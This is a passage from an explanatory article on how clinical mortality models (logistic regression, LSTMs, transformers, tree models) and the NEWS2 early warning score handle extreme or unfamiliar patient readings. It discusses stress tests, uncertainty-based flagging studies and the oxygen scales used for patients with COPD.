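| Systolic blood pressure | 25.4% | 25.4% | 35.2% | 30.0% |
| Blood glucose | About 33% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Average | About 21.5% | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |

With alarm thresholds set so that no normal reading triggered a false alarm, logistic regression and the LSTM each detected about a fifth of the dangerous readings, and the channel-wise LSTM detected about 1%. The channel-wise LSTM estimated an average risk of 5% for very fast breathing and no more than 8% for temperatures below 34°C.

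Logistic regression and the LSTM had similar averages but detected different extremes. The regression was the only one of the three models to respond much to low oxygen. Because its effects are straight lines, it could detect danger at no more than one end of each vital sign's range. The LSTM produced a U-shaped curve only for systolic pressure, and it missed slow breathing and low oxygen.

The tests that changed two vital signs produced the patients most like the woman from the cold flat. Logistic regression raised no alert for patients with both slow breathing and a slow pulse. The invented ward regression failed on her in the same way, and it also lowered her predicted risk because of her low temperature. In the real regression, low temperature raised predicted risk, because the weight on temperature was strongly negative. Two equally simple regressions of the same form can therefore give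 low temperature opposite effects on predicted risk when one is fitted to feverish ward patients and the other to intensive care patients.

### Six abnormal vital signs

With six vital signs in the danger zone, logistic regression recognised 6.2% of the cases, the LSTM 45.7% and the channel-wise LSTM 69.3%. All these readings were abnormal, so failing to raise an alert was always an error. Each figure is the average of the results for critically low and critically high readings. The three models raised alerts for 12.3%, 68.8% and 98.4% of the patients when the six readings were critically low, but for 0.15%, 22.5% and 40.1% when they were critically high.

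The size of the alert threshold doesn't explain logistic regression's result. For the critically high readings, Pias and colleagues also compared each constructed patient's estimated risk with that of the healthy-looking survivor it was based on. Logistic regression gave the constructed patient a lower risk every time. The plot includes 12,694 constructed patients, which suggests it covers only one of the five survivors, but the alert rate across all five is hardly better.

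A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a regression's weights, for each standard deviation above the average, are −0.5 for temperature, −0.4 for systolic pressure, −0.3 for diastolic pressure, 0.3 for breathing rate, 0.2 for pulse and 0.1 for glucose, which add up to −0.6. If all six readings rise by three standard deviations, the log-odds fall by 1.8 and a predicted risk of 5% drops to 0.9%, because the high temperature and blood pressures wrongly lower the prediction by more than the high breathing rate, pulse and glucose correctly raise it. If all six fall by three standard deviations, the predicted risk rises from 5% to 24%, just above the alert threshold.

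Pias and colleagues give a similar explanation for the real model, which they call part of the reason. They averaged its weights for each measurement and found that 13 of the 17 averages were negative, so a higher reading generally meant a lower estimate. How much each vital sign contributed can only be inferred, because they did not break the sum down for individual patients and many of the 714 inputs describe variation rather than level.

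Some of the negative weights may come from patterns in the training data. In MIMIC-III, patients who died had a slightly lower average systolic pressure than survivors (116.9 against 120.8 mmHg), as well as a lower average diastolic pressure and temperature. If a model can learn only one direction for each vital sign, treating lower values as worse is reasonable for the intensive care population, but it is badly wrong for a patient with a systolic pressure of 290 mmHg and a temperature of 41°C.

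This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that simplicity limits confident errors. The regression was wrong about nearly every patient, in the same direction, and more wrong than either network. It fits better with the claim that simplicity makes errors easier to see, since a single chart of the regression's averaged weights was enough to suggest the cause. For the LSTM, the researchers mapped the activity of its 16 internal units as they varied one vital sign at a time. The activity barely changed with glucose or diastolic pressure, which confirmed which readings the network was not using but did not explain why.

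The channel-wise LSTM went from the worst model to the best as the number of abnormal readings grew. Pias and colleagues suggest that several abnormal vital signs give a model more clues. A hospital that tested the model on one vital sign at a time would have drawn the wrong conclusion about sicker patients. Testing only the sickest patients would have missed how rarely it responded to a single abnormal reading.

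### Patients who get worse, and other kinds of model

In the other 12 cases, the patient deteriorates over the 48 hours. The researchers started from three other survivors and altered their readings step by step in the direction that most affected the LSTM's output. One vital sign worsens in nine of these cases, and three vital signs worsen in the rest.

| Model | One worsening vital sign (9 patients) | Three worsening vital signs (3 patients) |
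|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM | 5 | 3 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 4 | 0 |

These alert counts come from the main text. The appendix gives 83% of the 12 cases for the LSTM and 67% for the channel-wise LSTM, which would be ten and eight patients, and the same four for the regression. Whichever counts are right, the LSTM probably had an advantage. The researchers had trained three copies of it, and for each of the nine patients with one worsening vital sign, at least one copy's estimate was 22% or 23%. This suggests that they stopped changing a record once the LSTM reached its alert threshold, which would make the comparison with the other models unfair.

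Pias and colleagues also used single vital signs to test a transformer, a network that relates all the hours of a record to one another at once. It responded more than the LSTM to fast breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature, and its curve for systolic pressure was U-shaped. But its estimates did not reflect the danger of very slow breathing or a high temperature, and they fluctuated considerably when the researchers trained the model on eICU.

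A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing. Two kinds of boosted trees, which add trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, barely responded to any vital sign. All three models are complex, so the ranking doesn't neatly follow complexity.

The researchers tried creating artificial examples of death by blending existing records, and giving deaths more weight in training, but the LSTM still missed most of the same dangers. In later work, Pias penalised an LSTM and a transformer during training whenever their estimates strayed from a hand-drawn risk curve. Both then responded to very low and very high glucose. The networks could therefore represent U-shaped risk, but had not learned it from patient records alone. Because medical ranges shaped both the curves and the tests, the improvement doesn't show that the new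 estimates are right for real patients.

The researchers also tested models on constructed patients with breast and lung cancer and found similar blind spots. They did not test logistic regression on those patients, so the results don't show how simple models compare with complex ones.

### Would these patients have died?

Doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases. The researchers labelled the rest by rule, using danger zones from the medical literature. A systolic pressure of 180, a breathing rate of 24 or a glucose level of 250 mg/dL for two days was enough for a patient to be labelled a "death". Many real patients with one such reading would survive intensive care, and the average breathing rate in the MIMIC-III data was already 21. The test counts a 10% risk estimate for these patients as wrong, even though it may be right.

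Other cases are too extreme. Of the 101 breathing rates tested, 60 are above 40 a minute, a range that Xu and colleagues treated as mostly artefact. The lowest oxygen saturation tested is zero, held for 48 hours. If the researchers drew the two blood pressures independently, as their description suggests, some patients have a diastolic pressure higher than their systolic pressure, which is impossible by definition.

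The training data may also have justified giving extreme readings little weight. Within a typical survivor's record in MIMIC-III, the breathing rate had a standard deviation of 22.3 breaths a minute, compared with 5.0 for patients who died. Survivors' breathing doesn't vary that much, so faulty entries are the more likely explanation. A model trained on such data could learn that an extreme breathing rate is often harmless, which would fit the records but endanger the rare patient whose reading is real.

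Even the healthy starting points are questionable, because three of the five survivors had average diastolic pressures between 55 and 56, and the study defines 60 or below as critically low. All five were real people with particular illnesses and treatments, and a model's response to a change in one vital sign can depend on the rest of the record. Tens of thousands of variations on these five records are therefore much weaker evidence about patients in general than about those five.

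The two reviewing doctors also co-wrote the paper, and they did not always agree. For one patient with a falling temperature, one doctor estimated a 90% risk of death and the other 40%. For another patient they estimated 40% and 30%, so both thought that a patient labelled "death" would probably live. Both of those estimates would still justify an alert at a 22% threshold, but the label doesn't show how uncertain the doctors were.

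The researchers also tested logistic regression in an unfavourable form. It had no splines or ranges to capture U-shaped risk. They penalised large weights a thousand times more strongly than the software does by default, which pulls estimates towards the average and makes an alert less likely. The appendix lists a tuned alert threshold for the LSTM and the tree models but none for the regression, and the 22% threshold in the main charts is the LSTM's. A stronger regression might have caught more single abnormalities. But neither the penalty nor the threshold easily explains why the regression's estimates fell when six readings became dangerously high. Splines would be the obvious remedy for that.

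With 714 inputs, the regression wasn't especially simple either. Advocates of simple models usually mean a formula with perhaps a dozen weights that a doctor can read. The study shows how an off-the-shelf regression behaves, which is useful because hospitals and researchers use such models, but it doesn't test the best simple model a careful developer could build.

### How NEWS2 would score them

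Pias and colleagues did not test a points-based score, but readers can calculate a partial NEWS2 score for the six patients with several abnormal readings whom the doctors reviewed. The appendix lists four of the measurements that NEWS2 uses. The totals below are minimums because they leave out temperature, consciousness and extra oxygen.

| Patient | Systolic pressure | Breaths per minute | Pulse | Oxygen saturation | Doctors' average risk | LSTM's risk | NEWS2, at least |
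|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 37 | 21 | 34% | 85% | 8% | 12 |
| 2 | 79 | 41 | 20 | 43% | 85% | 14% | 12 |
| 3 | 61 | 42 | 48 | 26% | 87.5% | 61% | 10 |
| 4 | 61 | 42 | 48 | 20% | 87.5% | 56% | 10 |
| 5 | 223 | 30 | 117 | 68% | 50% | 12% | 11 |
| 6 | 295 | 45 | 136 | 62% | 57.5% | 46% | 12 |

All six patients score well above the 7-point threshold for an emergency response, but the LSTM would have raised an alert for only three. The first patient gets 3 points for each of the four readings. The third gets only 1 point for a pulse of 48, but the total is still high enough for an emergency response.

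NEWS2 would also catch every patient whose six vital signs all stayed in the low danger zones. A systolic pressure of 90 or below scores 3 points, a temperature of 35°C or below scores 3, and a breathing rate of 10 or below scores at least 1, for a total of at least 7 without counting the pulse. Logistic regression caught 12.3% of these patients. NEWS2 might miss some patients in the high zones. A systolic pressure of 260, a temperature of 40.5°C, 60 breaths a minute and a pulse of 150 add up to 11 points. But a patient at the mild end of these zones, with a systolic pressure of 180, a temperature of 39.0°C, 24 breaths a minute and a pulse of 105, would score only 0, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4.

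NEWS2 would do worse on single abnormalities than its totals for the sickest patients suggest. An extreme breathing rate alone leads to an urgent review but not an emergency one. NEWS2 doesn't score glucose or diastolic pressure, so a patient with a glucose level of 22 mg/dL would have a normal score until the low glucose made them confused or unresponsive. In the coma tests, the deepest coma would earn the same 3 points as new confusion, while logistic regression distinguished between them.

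These calculations favour NEWS2 because the researchers defined danger by ranges and NEWS2 awards points by ranges, so the two were bound to agree on most of the extreme cases. NEWS2 also estimates how urgently a patient needs attention rather than the risk of death, and tests on constructed emergencies don't show how often it would alert staff to patients who are fine. The results do show that a simple model can give sensible scores for readings on which another simple model fails, if its designers decided in advance what those readings mean.

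### Later stress tests

Testing only whether the estimated risk moves in the right direction avoids having to label invented patients as dead or alive. If a patient's condition gets worse and everything else stays the same, the estimated risk should not fall. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tried this on records from 303 heart patients, 61 of them held back for testing. They compared logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, and allowed falls of up to one percentage point.

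| Change to the patient | Logistic regression: risk fell | Random forest: risk fell | Neural network: risk fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years older | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Higher blood pressure | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Higher cholesterol | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| More ST depression | 87% | 77% | 77% |

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of oxygen. The regression broke three of the four rules more often than the other models did, but never broke the rule about age. Its weights are fixed, so a given change moves every patient's estimate in the same direction, and the rate at which it breaks a rule stays below 100% only because some changes are too small to count. A developer can find such an error by noticing a minus sign on a weight, whereas the other two models were wrong about only some patients.

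There is reason to doubt that these were errors. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, but in the original Cleveland data set about 46% had it and 54% did not. If they used a copy with the outcome reversed, the models were predicting the absence of heart disease, and a lower estimate after more ST depression would be correct. A reversed outcome would also explain why three different models with good discrimination all appeared to get one of the best-known warning signs backwards. Until someone checks the coding, the percentages are poor evidence about which kind of model is safer.

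Two other studies found similar reversals in models for other diseases. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026), researchers worsened seven features of bladder cancer patients one at a time, and the model's estimated risk of recurrence fell in 47.5% of the tests. Some of these drops may reflect real patterns in the patient data. But patients with more tumours did have more recurrence, and the model still lowered its estimate in 19.7% of the tests that added tumours. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) describes an organ transplant model that predicted better survival for many patients after they developed cancer. This happened for 12% of patients aged 40 to 59, and the rate varied considerably between age groups, so a check on a few patients of similar age could have missed it.

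Constructed cases are more believable when they start from the records of patients who are already ill, because nobody has to invent a combination of extreme readings. *Vital Trace* (2026) describes a test that moves abnormal readings towards normal and checks that the estimated risk falls. For example, it changes oxygen saturation to 95% if it was below 92%, or breathing rate to 20 if it was above 24. The test can't show how a model would treat patients with more extreme readings than those in the records.

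Independent review is also possible if the test set is small. For *Physiology as Topology* (2026), three clinicians who were not on the team that wrote the expected answers judged all 78 pairs of constructed cases without seeing those answers. They assessed how the patient's condition should change, for better or worse, and how long the change should take. Nobody could check 177,507 cases this way, but most of those are small variations on the same few patterns, so a sample from each pattern would have shown which labels doctors accept.

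## Whether models become less sure about unfamiliar patients

The estimate of 0.18% for the woman from the cold flat would be less dangerous if it came with a warning that the training data held few patients like her. Researchers can calculate such a warning from a model's own output in several ways. Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, tried them on intensive care records and included logistic regression among the models tested. Both are old for machine learning research, but they are still useful here because most later benchmarks on patient records leave out logistic regression.

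### How researchers measure a model's doubt

The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is how close its predicted probability, p, is to 50%. Some researchers report the probability of the more likely outcome, and others report the entropy, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is highest when p is 0.5. With only two outcomes, both measures rank patients by uncertainty in the same order.

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and compare their estimates. Suppose four networks each estimate a patient's risk at 50%. The outcome is uncertain, but the estimates agree, so their standard deviation is zero. If two networks estimate 5% and two estimate 95%, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 45 percentage points because the networks have learned incompatible things about such patients. Mutual information is the entropy of the average estimate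 minus the average entropy of the separate estimates. It is zero in the first case and about 0.49 in the second. A single network can produce a similar spread if the software switches off random units on each run or draws the weights from a range of plausible values.

A logistic regression normally gives only one estimate per patient, so its uncertainty is measured by how close that estimate is to 50%. A statistician could add a confidence interval, but that wouldn't expose a typing error either. In the earlier invented regression, respiratory rate is the only input and has a weight of 0.1. If that weight has a standard error of 0.02, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 18% to 58% at 40 breaths a minute, and from 99.7% to almost 100% at the mistyped 160. The interval for the log-odds is six times as wide at 160, but the log-odds are so high there that the whole interval corresponds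 to risks near 100%.

Researchers test whether a model is less certain about unfamiliar patients by mixing them with familiar ones and calculating an AUROC for the model's uncertainty instead of its predicted risk. This flagging score is the probability that the model is less certain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient than about a randomly chosen familiar one. A score near 0 is worse than useless, because the model is more certain about the unfamiliar patients.

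### Corrupted readings

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict death in intensive care patients. They used the same task and Boston stays as Pias and colleagues later did, plus 38,072 stays from eICU, and converted each record into 588 numbers. On ordinary test patients, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.835 in the Boston data and 0.823 in eICU, slightly below the 0.847 and 0.842 of a plain neural network.

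They then picked one of the 588 numbers at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, repeating this for 100 different numbers. A useful measure of doubt would rise with the multiplier, but for most of the models doubt fell, and the flagging scores dropped far below 0.5. Logistic regression isn't among the notable exceptions listed in the study.

This follows from the regression's arithmetic. In an invented example, one input has a weight of 0.05 per standard deviation, and two patients each have an estimated risk of 5%. One patient is one standard deviation above average on that input, and the other is one below.

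| Input multiplied by | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient above average | 5% | 7.6% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| Patient below average | 5% | 3.2% | 0.04% | Under 0.01% |

The model's uncertainty about the first patient rises until the estimate reaches 50%, then falls toward zero, while its uncertainty about the second patient only falls. With hundreds of inputs, each weight may be small, but a large enough error in one input still outweighs all the others. The networks that failed did so for much the same reason, because a ReLU network behaves like a regression far from its training data. Ulmer and Cinà later showed that averaging several networks does not reliably help.

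Two of the exceptions were neural networks. One was an ensemble that kept its members' estimates diverse by pulling each member towards a different random starting point during training. The other drew its weights from a range of values, but it predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the Boston data. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it was uncertain because it had learned too little.

The other two exceptions don't predict death. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) summarises the training data with a few weighted sums and measures how improbable a new patient is. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each record, and a badly rebuilt record suggests an unfamiliar patient.

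### Groups left out of training

Multiplying a value by 10,000 resembles a corrupted record more than an unusual patient. For a more realistic test, the same study left whole groups of patients out of training and then ran the models on them. The groups were newborns and patients of a particular sex, ethnicity, admission type or diagnosis. The models' uncertainty estimates distinguished only the newborns, and even PPCA and the autoencoder detected the other groups poorly.

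When the Boston models were trained only on planned admissions, they performed worse on emergency patients. The plain network's AUROC was 0.74 and logistic regression's was 0.72, compared with roughly 0.84 for both on the usual test patients. Yet the models' uncertainty estimates were barely better than chance at identifying the emergency patients. A hospital would have received worse predictions with no warning, and Ulmer and colleagues point out that it might have treated several such patients before anyone noticed.

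The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the Boston patients, so the models had to learn from the remaining 13%. Some of the drop may come from having so little training data, and emergency patients may also be harder for any model to rank. In eICU, where emergency admissions were only 2.8% of patients, one of the networks ranked them with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.84 overall.

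Logistic regression gained no advantage on the groups it had not trained on. It usually matched the plain network or scored a few hundredths lower, and the gap was widest for white patients in eICU, at 0.76 against 0.81. For newborns in the Boston data, it scored 0.38 and most of the networks scored 0.34 to 0.36. These scores are all worse than guessing, meaning that a baby who died was more likely than not to have a lower estimated risk than one who survived.

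The last test applied models trained on the Boston data to eICU patients, and vice versa. Again, most models' uncertainty estimates didn't reliably show that the patients came from elsewhere, even though the two sets of records hardly overlapped when plotted together. But the models still performed well. The regression's AUROC was 0.84 in one direction and 0.86 in the other, and the plain network's was 0.87 in both.

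### Adults, children and newborns

*BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) used patient groups that differed more. It combined the Boston database, which covers adults and newborns, with records from a Chinese children's hospital, and used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict death. Three of the seven algorithms it compared are meant to become less sure about patients unlike those in their training data. A Gaussian process bases each estimate on how similar the new patient is to the training patients. A Mondrian forest is a variant of the random forest, and SNGP is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

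The table shows results for models trained on adults and tested on children, and for models trained on newborns and tested on adults. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk after grouping patients by predicted risk, so lower is better.

| Model | Adults to children: AUROC | Calibration error | Flagging score | Newborns to adults: AUROC | Calibration error | Flagging score |
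|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.459 | 0.114 | 0.229 | 0.562 | 0.370 | 0.576 |
| Gaussian process | 0.685 | 0.243 | 0.784 | 0.594 | 0.438 | 0.999 |
| Random forest | 0.567 | 0.192 | 0.684 | 0.540 | 0.239 | 0.914 |
| Mondrian forest | 0.590 | 0.152 | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.168 | 0.976 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.307 | 0.117 | 0.456 | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Bayesian recurrent network | 0.381 | 0.177 | 0.536 | 0.383 | 0.129 | 0.020 |
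| SNGP | 0.528 | 0.152 | 0.309 | 0.459 | 0.387 | 1.000 |

The adult-trained regression ranked children slightly worse than chance. The multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, did much worse and tended to rank them in reverse order. The regression was also more certain about children than about adults. When a randomly chosen child was compared with a randomly chosen adult, the child got the more confident estimate 77% of the time. These results depended on the task, however. In predicting whether a patient would stay at least three more days, the two models had nearly the same AUROC for children (0.366 for the regression and 0.364 for the perceptron), but the regression's flagging score was 0.185 and the perceptron's was 0.719.

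The Gaussian process had the best ranking and the highest flagging score for children, but the worst calibration. The high flagging score and poor calibration are probably linked. Only 6% of the children died, so a model whose estimates move towards 50% as its uncertainty increases will greatly overestimate their risk.

The newborn-trained models show that a single measure can mislead. Logistic regression ranked adults better than the perceptron did, but its calibration error was almost three times as large. The perceptron's flagging score of 0.000 means that it gave nearly every adult a more confident estimate than nearly every newborn. Since 13.3% of the adults died, a model that gave every adult a risk of zero would have a calibration error of about 0.133. The perceptron's 0.127 suggests that it did almost exactly that. If so, nearly every adult death was a confident error, and the perceptron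 would have raised almost no alarms on a ward. The regression's 0.370 is too large to come from underestimates alone, so it must have given many adults a risk that was far too high, which would have caused false alarms.

This is the closest the study comes to showing a simple model failing more safely, but it could easily be chance. Avati and colleagues cut every training set to the size of the smallest, about 6,100 patients. Only 0.5% of newborns died, so the newborn-trained models learned from about 30 deaths, and the newborn test set would have had around eight. The adult-trained regression had an AUROC of 0.935 on those newborns, whereas the adult-trained regression in Ulmer and colleagues' study scored 0.38 on newborns from the same database.

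There are other reasons for caution. For six of the seven algorithms, the inputs mainly recorded whether a code, such as one for a drug or a laboratory test, appeared in the patient's record, so the regression was nothing like a bedside formula, as in the study by Pias and colleagues. The calibration errors are also suspiciously high. Even when the models trained on adults were tested on other adults, the errors ranged from 0.175 to 0.221, all worse than the 0.133 for predicting that nobody dies. Either the models badly overestimated risk even for adults or something went wrong in the calculation, so small differences in calibration error mean little.

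### When more doubt is not better

Avati and colleagues also trained models on patients aged 15 to 50 and tested them on older patients, who differ more from the training group with each decade of age.

| Age of test patients | 15–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 70–80 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, AUROC | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.711 | 0.661 | 0.611 |
| Multilayer perceptron, AUROC | 0.767 | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.614 |
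| Logistic regression, flagging score | – | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.603 | 0.713 |
| Death rate | 7.2% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

In this test, the network and the regression both got worse gradually and by about the same amount. The regression's estimates also appear to become less certain as patients become less familiar, but this could be because the less familiar patients are older and die more often. If a model correctly gave older patients higher risk estimates, those estimates would be closer to 50%, and the flagging score would count this as uncertainty even if the model had trained on thousands of people over 80.

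Closeness to 50% is a poor measure of doubt when deaths are rare. Suppose a ward acts at a risk of 10%, and two unfamiliar patients have estimates of 11% and 45%. By this measure the 45% estimate is more doubtful, but staff would treat it as a clear alarm and the 11% as borderline. Avati and colleagues suggest measuring the distance from the threshold that best separates patients who die from those who survive. The two measures can disagree about which patients are doubtful, so it is ambiguous which patients to flag from scores like those above. Neither measure would have flagged the woman from the cold flat, whose 0.18% is far from both 10% and 50%.

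A model also needn't be less sure about a group that it predicts well. The regression that Avati and colleagues trained only on men ranked women with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.765 for men, and its calibration was the same for both. Its flagging score for women was 0.496. Ulmer and colleagues would count that as a failure to notice an unfamiliar group, but Avati and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty would have been wrong. The same objection applies to the swapped databases, where predictions remained good, but not to the emergency admissions, where predictions got worse while uncertainty stayed the same. The result for emergency admissions therefore remains the most worrying in either study.

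Patients can also be unfamiliar because of unusual values in variables that don't help predict the outcome. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that scores based on a model's uncertainty usually don't separate these values from unusual values in variables that do help.

### Benchmarks since 2021

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the corruption test with newer networks on eICU and MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database. Some of its eICU scores show how much flagging depends on the type of network and the measure of doubt.

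| One input multiplied by | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, closeness to 50% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Transformer, closeness to 50% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Plain network, distance from training patients | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| PPCA | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The plain network again became more certain as the data got worse, while the transformer became less certain. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates the inputs to one another. Another plausible explanation is layer normalisation, which limits a transformer's raw outputs, since a third network that used batch normalisation instead failed much as the plain one did. But in a toy example with two inputs, the transformer's confidence still grew in some directions away from the data.

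The method in the third row ignores how confident the plain network's prediction is and measures how far the network's internal representation of each patient is from those of the training patients. PPCA, which did better still, is one of the simplest methods in the benchmark, and it can run alongside a predictive model of any complexity. None of the methods detected unfamiliar patients whose data resembled the training data. When eICU patients over 70 were the familiar group, every score for flagging younger patients was between 0.44 and 0.52. Some of these younger patients may not have needed flagging, but the benchmark doesn't show how well the models predicted their risk.

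Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, tested transformers on the same Boston task with subtler corruption. They replaced some of a patient's readings with readings from other patients, so that each value was realistic but the combination might not be. They set the doubt threshold to flag 30% of ordinary test patients. An ensemble of eight transformers still missed 33.7% of the altered patients, and transformers with an SNGP layer missed 22.3%. Both missed fewer than 2% when the replacements were random numbers. The woman from the cold flat was difficult because her readings were plausible individually but unusual in combination, and these methods were least reliable on such combinations, even with so many false alarms. Some of the altered patients may have looked ordinary, though, because similar pulses and blood pressures often recur in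 the records.

A different problem appears in tabular foundation models, networks that use labelled examples from a new table of data to make predictions for it, with no further training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, used 14 tables to test whether these models could accept known kinds of case from new sources while rejecting kinds they had no examples of. On a data set of gestures, one model's typical confidence was 0.98 for known kinds from familiar sources, 0.51 for known kinds from new sources and 0.76 for a kind with no examples. The model was more confident about cases it should have rejected than about known kinds from new sources. If the same happens with patient records, a hospital that installs a model from elsewhere could get fewer warnings about truly unusual patients than about ordinary ones.

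None of these later medical benchmarks includes logistic regression. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) also tests its detection method on the benchmark from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, using a transformer. The closest recent simple baseline comes from a laboratory study, *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, which includes Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Its uncertainty and that of a neural network ensemble were the most responsive to small artificial shifts in the data, and kept rising as the shifts grew. The uncertainty of a random forest hardly changed until the shift was large, and then jumped.

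A linear model can therefore signal unfamiliar data as well as an ensemble of networks can, at least when it predicts a quantity such as how strongly cells respond to a drug. A linear model puts no ceiling on that quantity, so a wider range of plausible weights always gives a wider range of predictions. A model of the risk of death converts its sum to a probability, and this conversion squeezed the interval at 160 breaths a minute into the last 0.3%. Also reporting the interval for the log-odds would keep the warning visible, but the studies of patient records did not test that.

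## How scores perform in patients whose normal readings are unusual

A man with long-standing lung disease can feel well at home with a blood oxygen saturation of 89%, which is rare in the general population but normal for him. In other patients, age, medicines or another condition can keep a reading in the usual range while they become seriously ill. A score that uses the same ranges for everyone may raise a false alarm for the man with lung disease and miss illness in the others. Hospitals treat enough patients of some of these kinds that researchers can count deaths instead of constructing test cases.

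### Low oxygen in chronic lung disease

Suppose the man has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. On the standard NEWS2 oxygen scale, 89% on room air scores 3 points, which is enough on its own for an urgent review. If he catches a mild chest infection, with a pulse of 95 and a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute, his total rises to 6.

*A validation of the National Early Warning Score to predict outcome* (Hodgson, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2017) measured how much COPD inflates the original NEWS, which has only the standard oxygen scale. The median score on arrival was 4 for patients with a COPD flare-up and 1 for other acute medical patients, although 4.5% of each group died. The score ranked COPD patients by risk almost as well as it ranked the others (AUROC 0.74 against 0.77), but COPD patients who scored 5 or more had about half the risk of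 death of other patients who did (8% against 17%).

NEWS2 has an alternative scale for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which the lungs don't clear enough carbon dioxide. Too much extra oxygen can make this worse, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92%. If the man has this condition, his 89% scores 0 on the alternative scale, and a fall to 85% scores 2. The standard scale gives 3 points at both levels, so his score wouldn't change. The alternative scale also adds points when a patient on extra oxygen has a saturation above the target range. At 97%, such a patient gets 3 points for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen itself.

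### Fewer false alarms and more missed deaths

In *NEWS 2 – too little evidence to implement?* (2018), Hodgson's group applied the alternative scale to 2,361 admissions for COPD flare-ups. Of the 123 patients who died, 62 had scored at least 7 on arrival, and the alternative scale would have moved 27 of them into a lower band. It would also have moved down 291 of the 440 high scorers who survived, removing nearly eleven false alarms for each patient it downgraded who died. Some of the downgraded patients may still have scored the 5 or 6 that calls for an urgent review.

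These counts imply that 19% of the patients who kept their high score on the alternative scale died, compared with 8.5% of those who lost it. The scale separated sicker patients from less sick ones, but 8.5% is still higher than the 5% death rate for the whole group, so low oxygen was a warning sign even in people with COPD.

Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Modifications of the National Early Warning Score for patients with chronic respiratory disease*, found a similar trade-off with three other adjustments to NEWS. In 11,266 Danish patients, the adjustments lowered the band of 33% to 52% of the totals that required a doctor. All three raised fewer false alarms but detected fewer of the patients who died or went to intensive care within 48 hours. Hodgson's group notes that downgraded patients in a large Danish study had these outcomes more often than patients who reached the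 same band without an adjustment.

*A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score…* (Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study to compare both scales. It covers 251,266 admissions at five English hospitals. In the table below, "deaths detected" is the share of observation sets from the 24 hours before a death that scored 5 or more, and "false alarms" is the share of all other sets that scored 5 or more.

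| Patients | Deaths detected, standard scale | Deaths detected, alternative scale | False alarms, standard scale | False alarms, alternative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented hypercapnic failure | 90.7% | 80.9% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| At risk of it, from diagnosis codes | 78.5% | 73.2% | 17.6% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 72.0% | 73.5% | 6.4% | 12.6% |

In the patients for whom the Royal College of Physicians designed it, the alternative scale cut false alarms by about a quarter but doubled the share of missed warnings, from 9.3% to 19.1%. The AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.841, so a lower alert threshold would not fully make up for the loss. One possible reason is that 77.4% of these admissions included at least one saturation above 92% on room air. For many of these patients, a reading of 89%, which scores no points on the alternative scale, may have been a real drop.

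Echevarria, Steer and Bourke (2019), in *Comparison of early warning scores in patients with COPD exacerbation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 2,645 patients with COPD confirmed by breathing tests, and recommended the alternative scale for all such patients during a flare-up. The share scoring 5 or more on arrival fell from 74.7% with the original NEWS to 62.1%, and the AUROC for death in hospital rose from 0.65 to 0.72. None of the patients with a low score died the same day. Echevarria and colleagues object that the studies by Hodgson's and Pimentel's groups left out new confusion, which NEWS2 also added to the score.

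The objection is a fair criticism of those studies' conclusion about NEWS2 as a whole, but it doesn't show that the oxygen scale helps. When Echevarria and colleagues left confusion out of their calculation, the AUROC dropped to 0.68, so more than half of the improvement over the original NEWS came from counting confusion. Pimentel and colleagues counted confusion in neither version, which isolates the effect of the oxygen scale. They also tested every set of observations against death within a day, which is closer to how wards use the score than predicting the outcome of a whole stay from the first reading.

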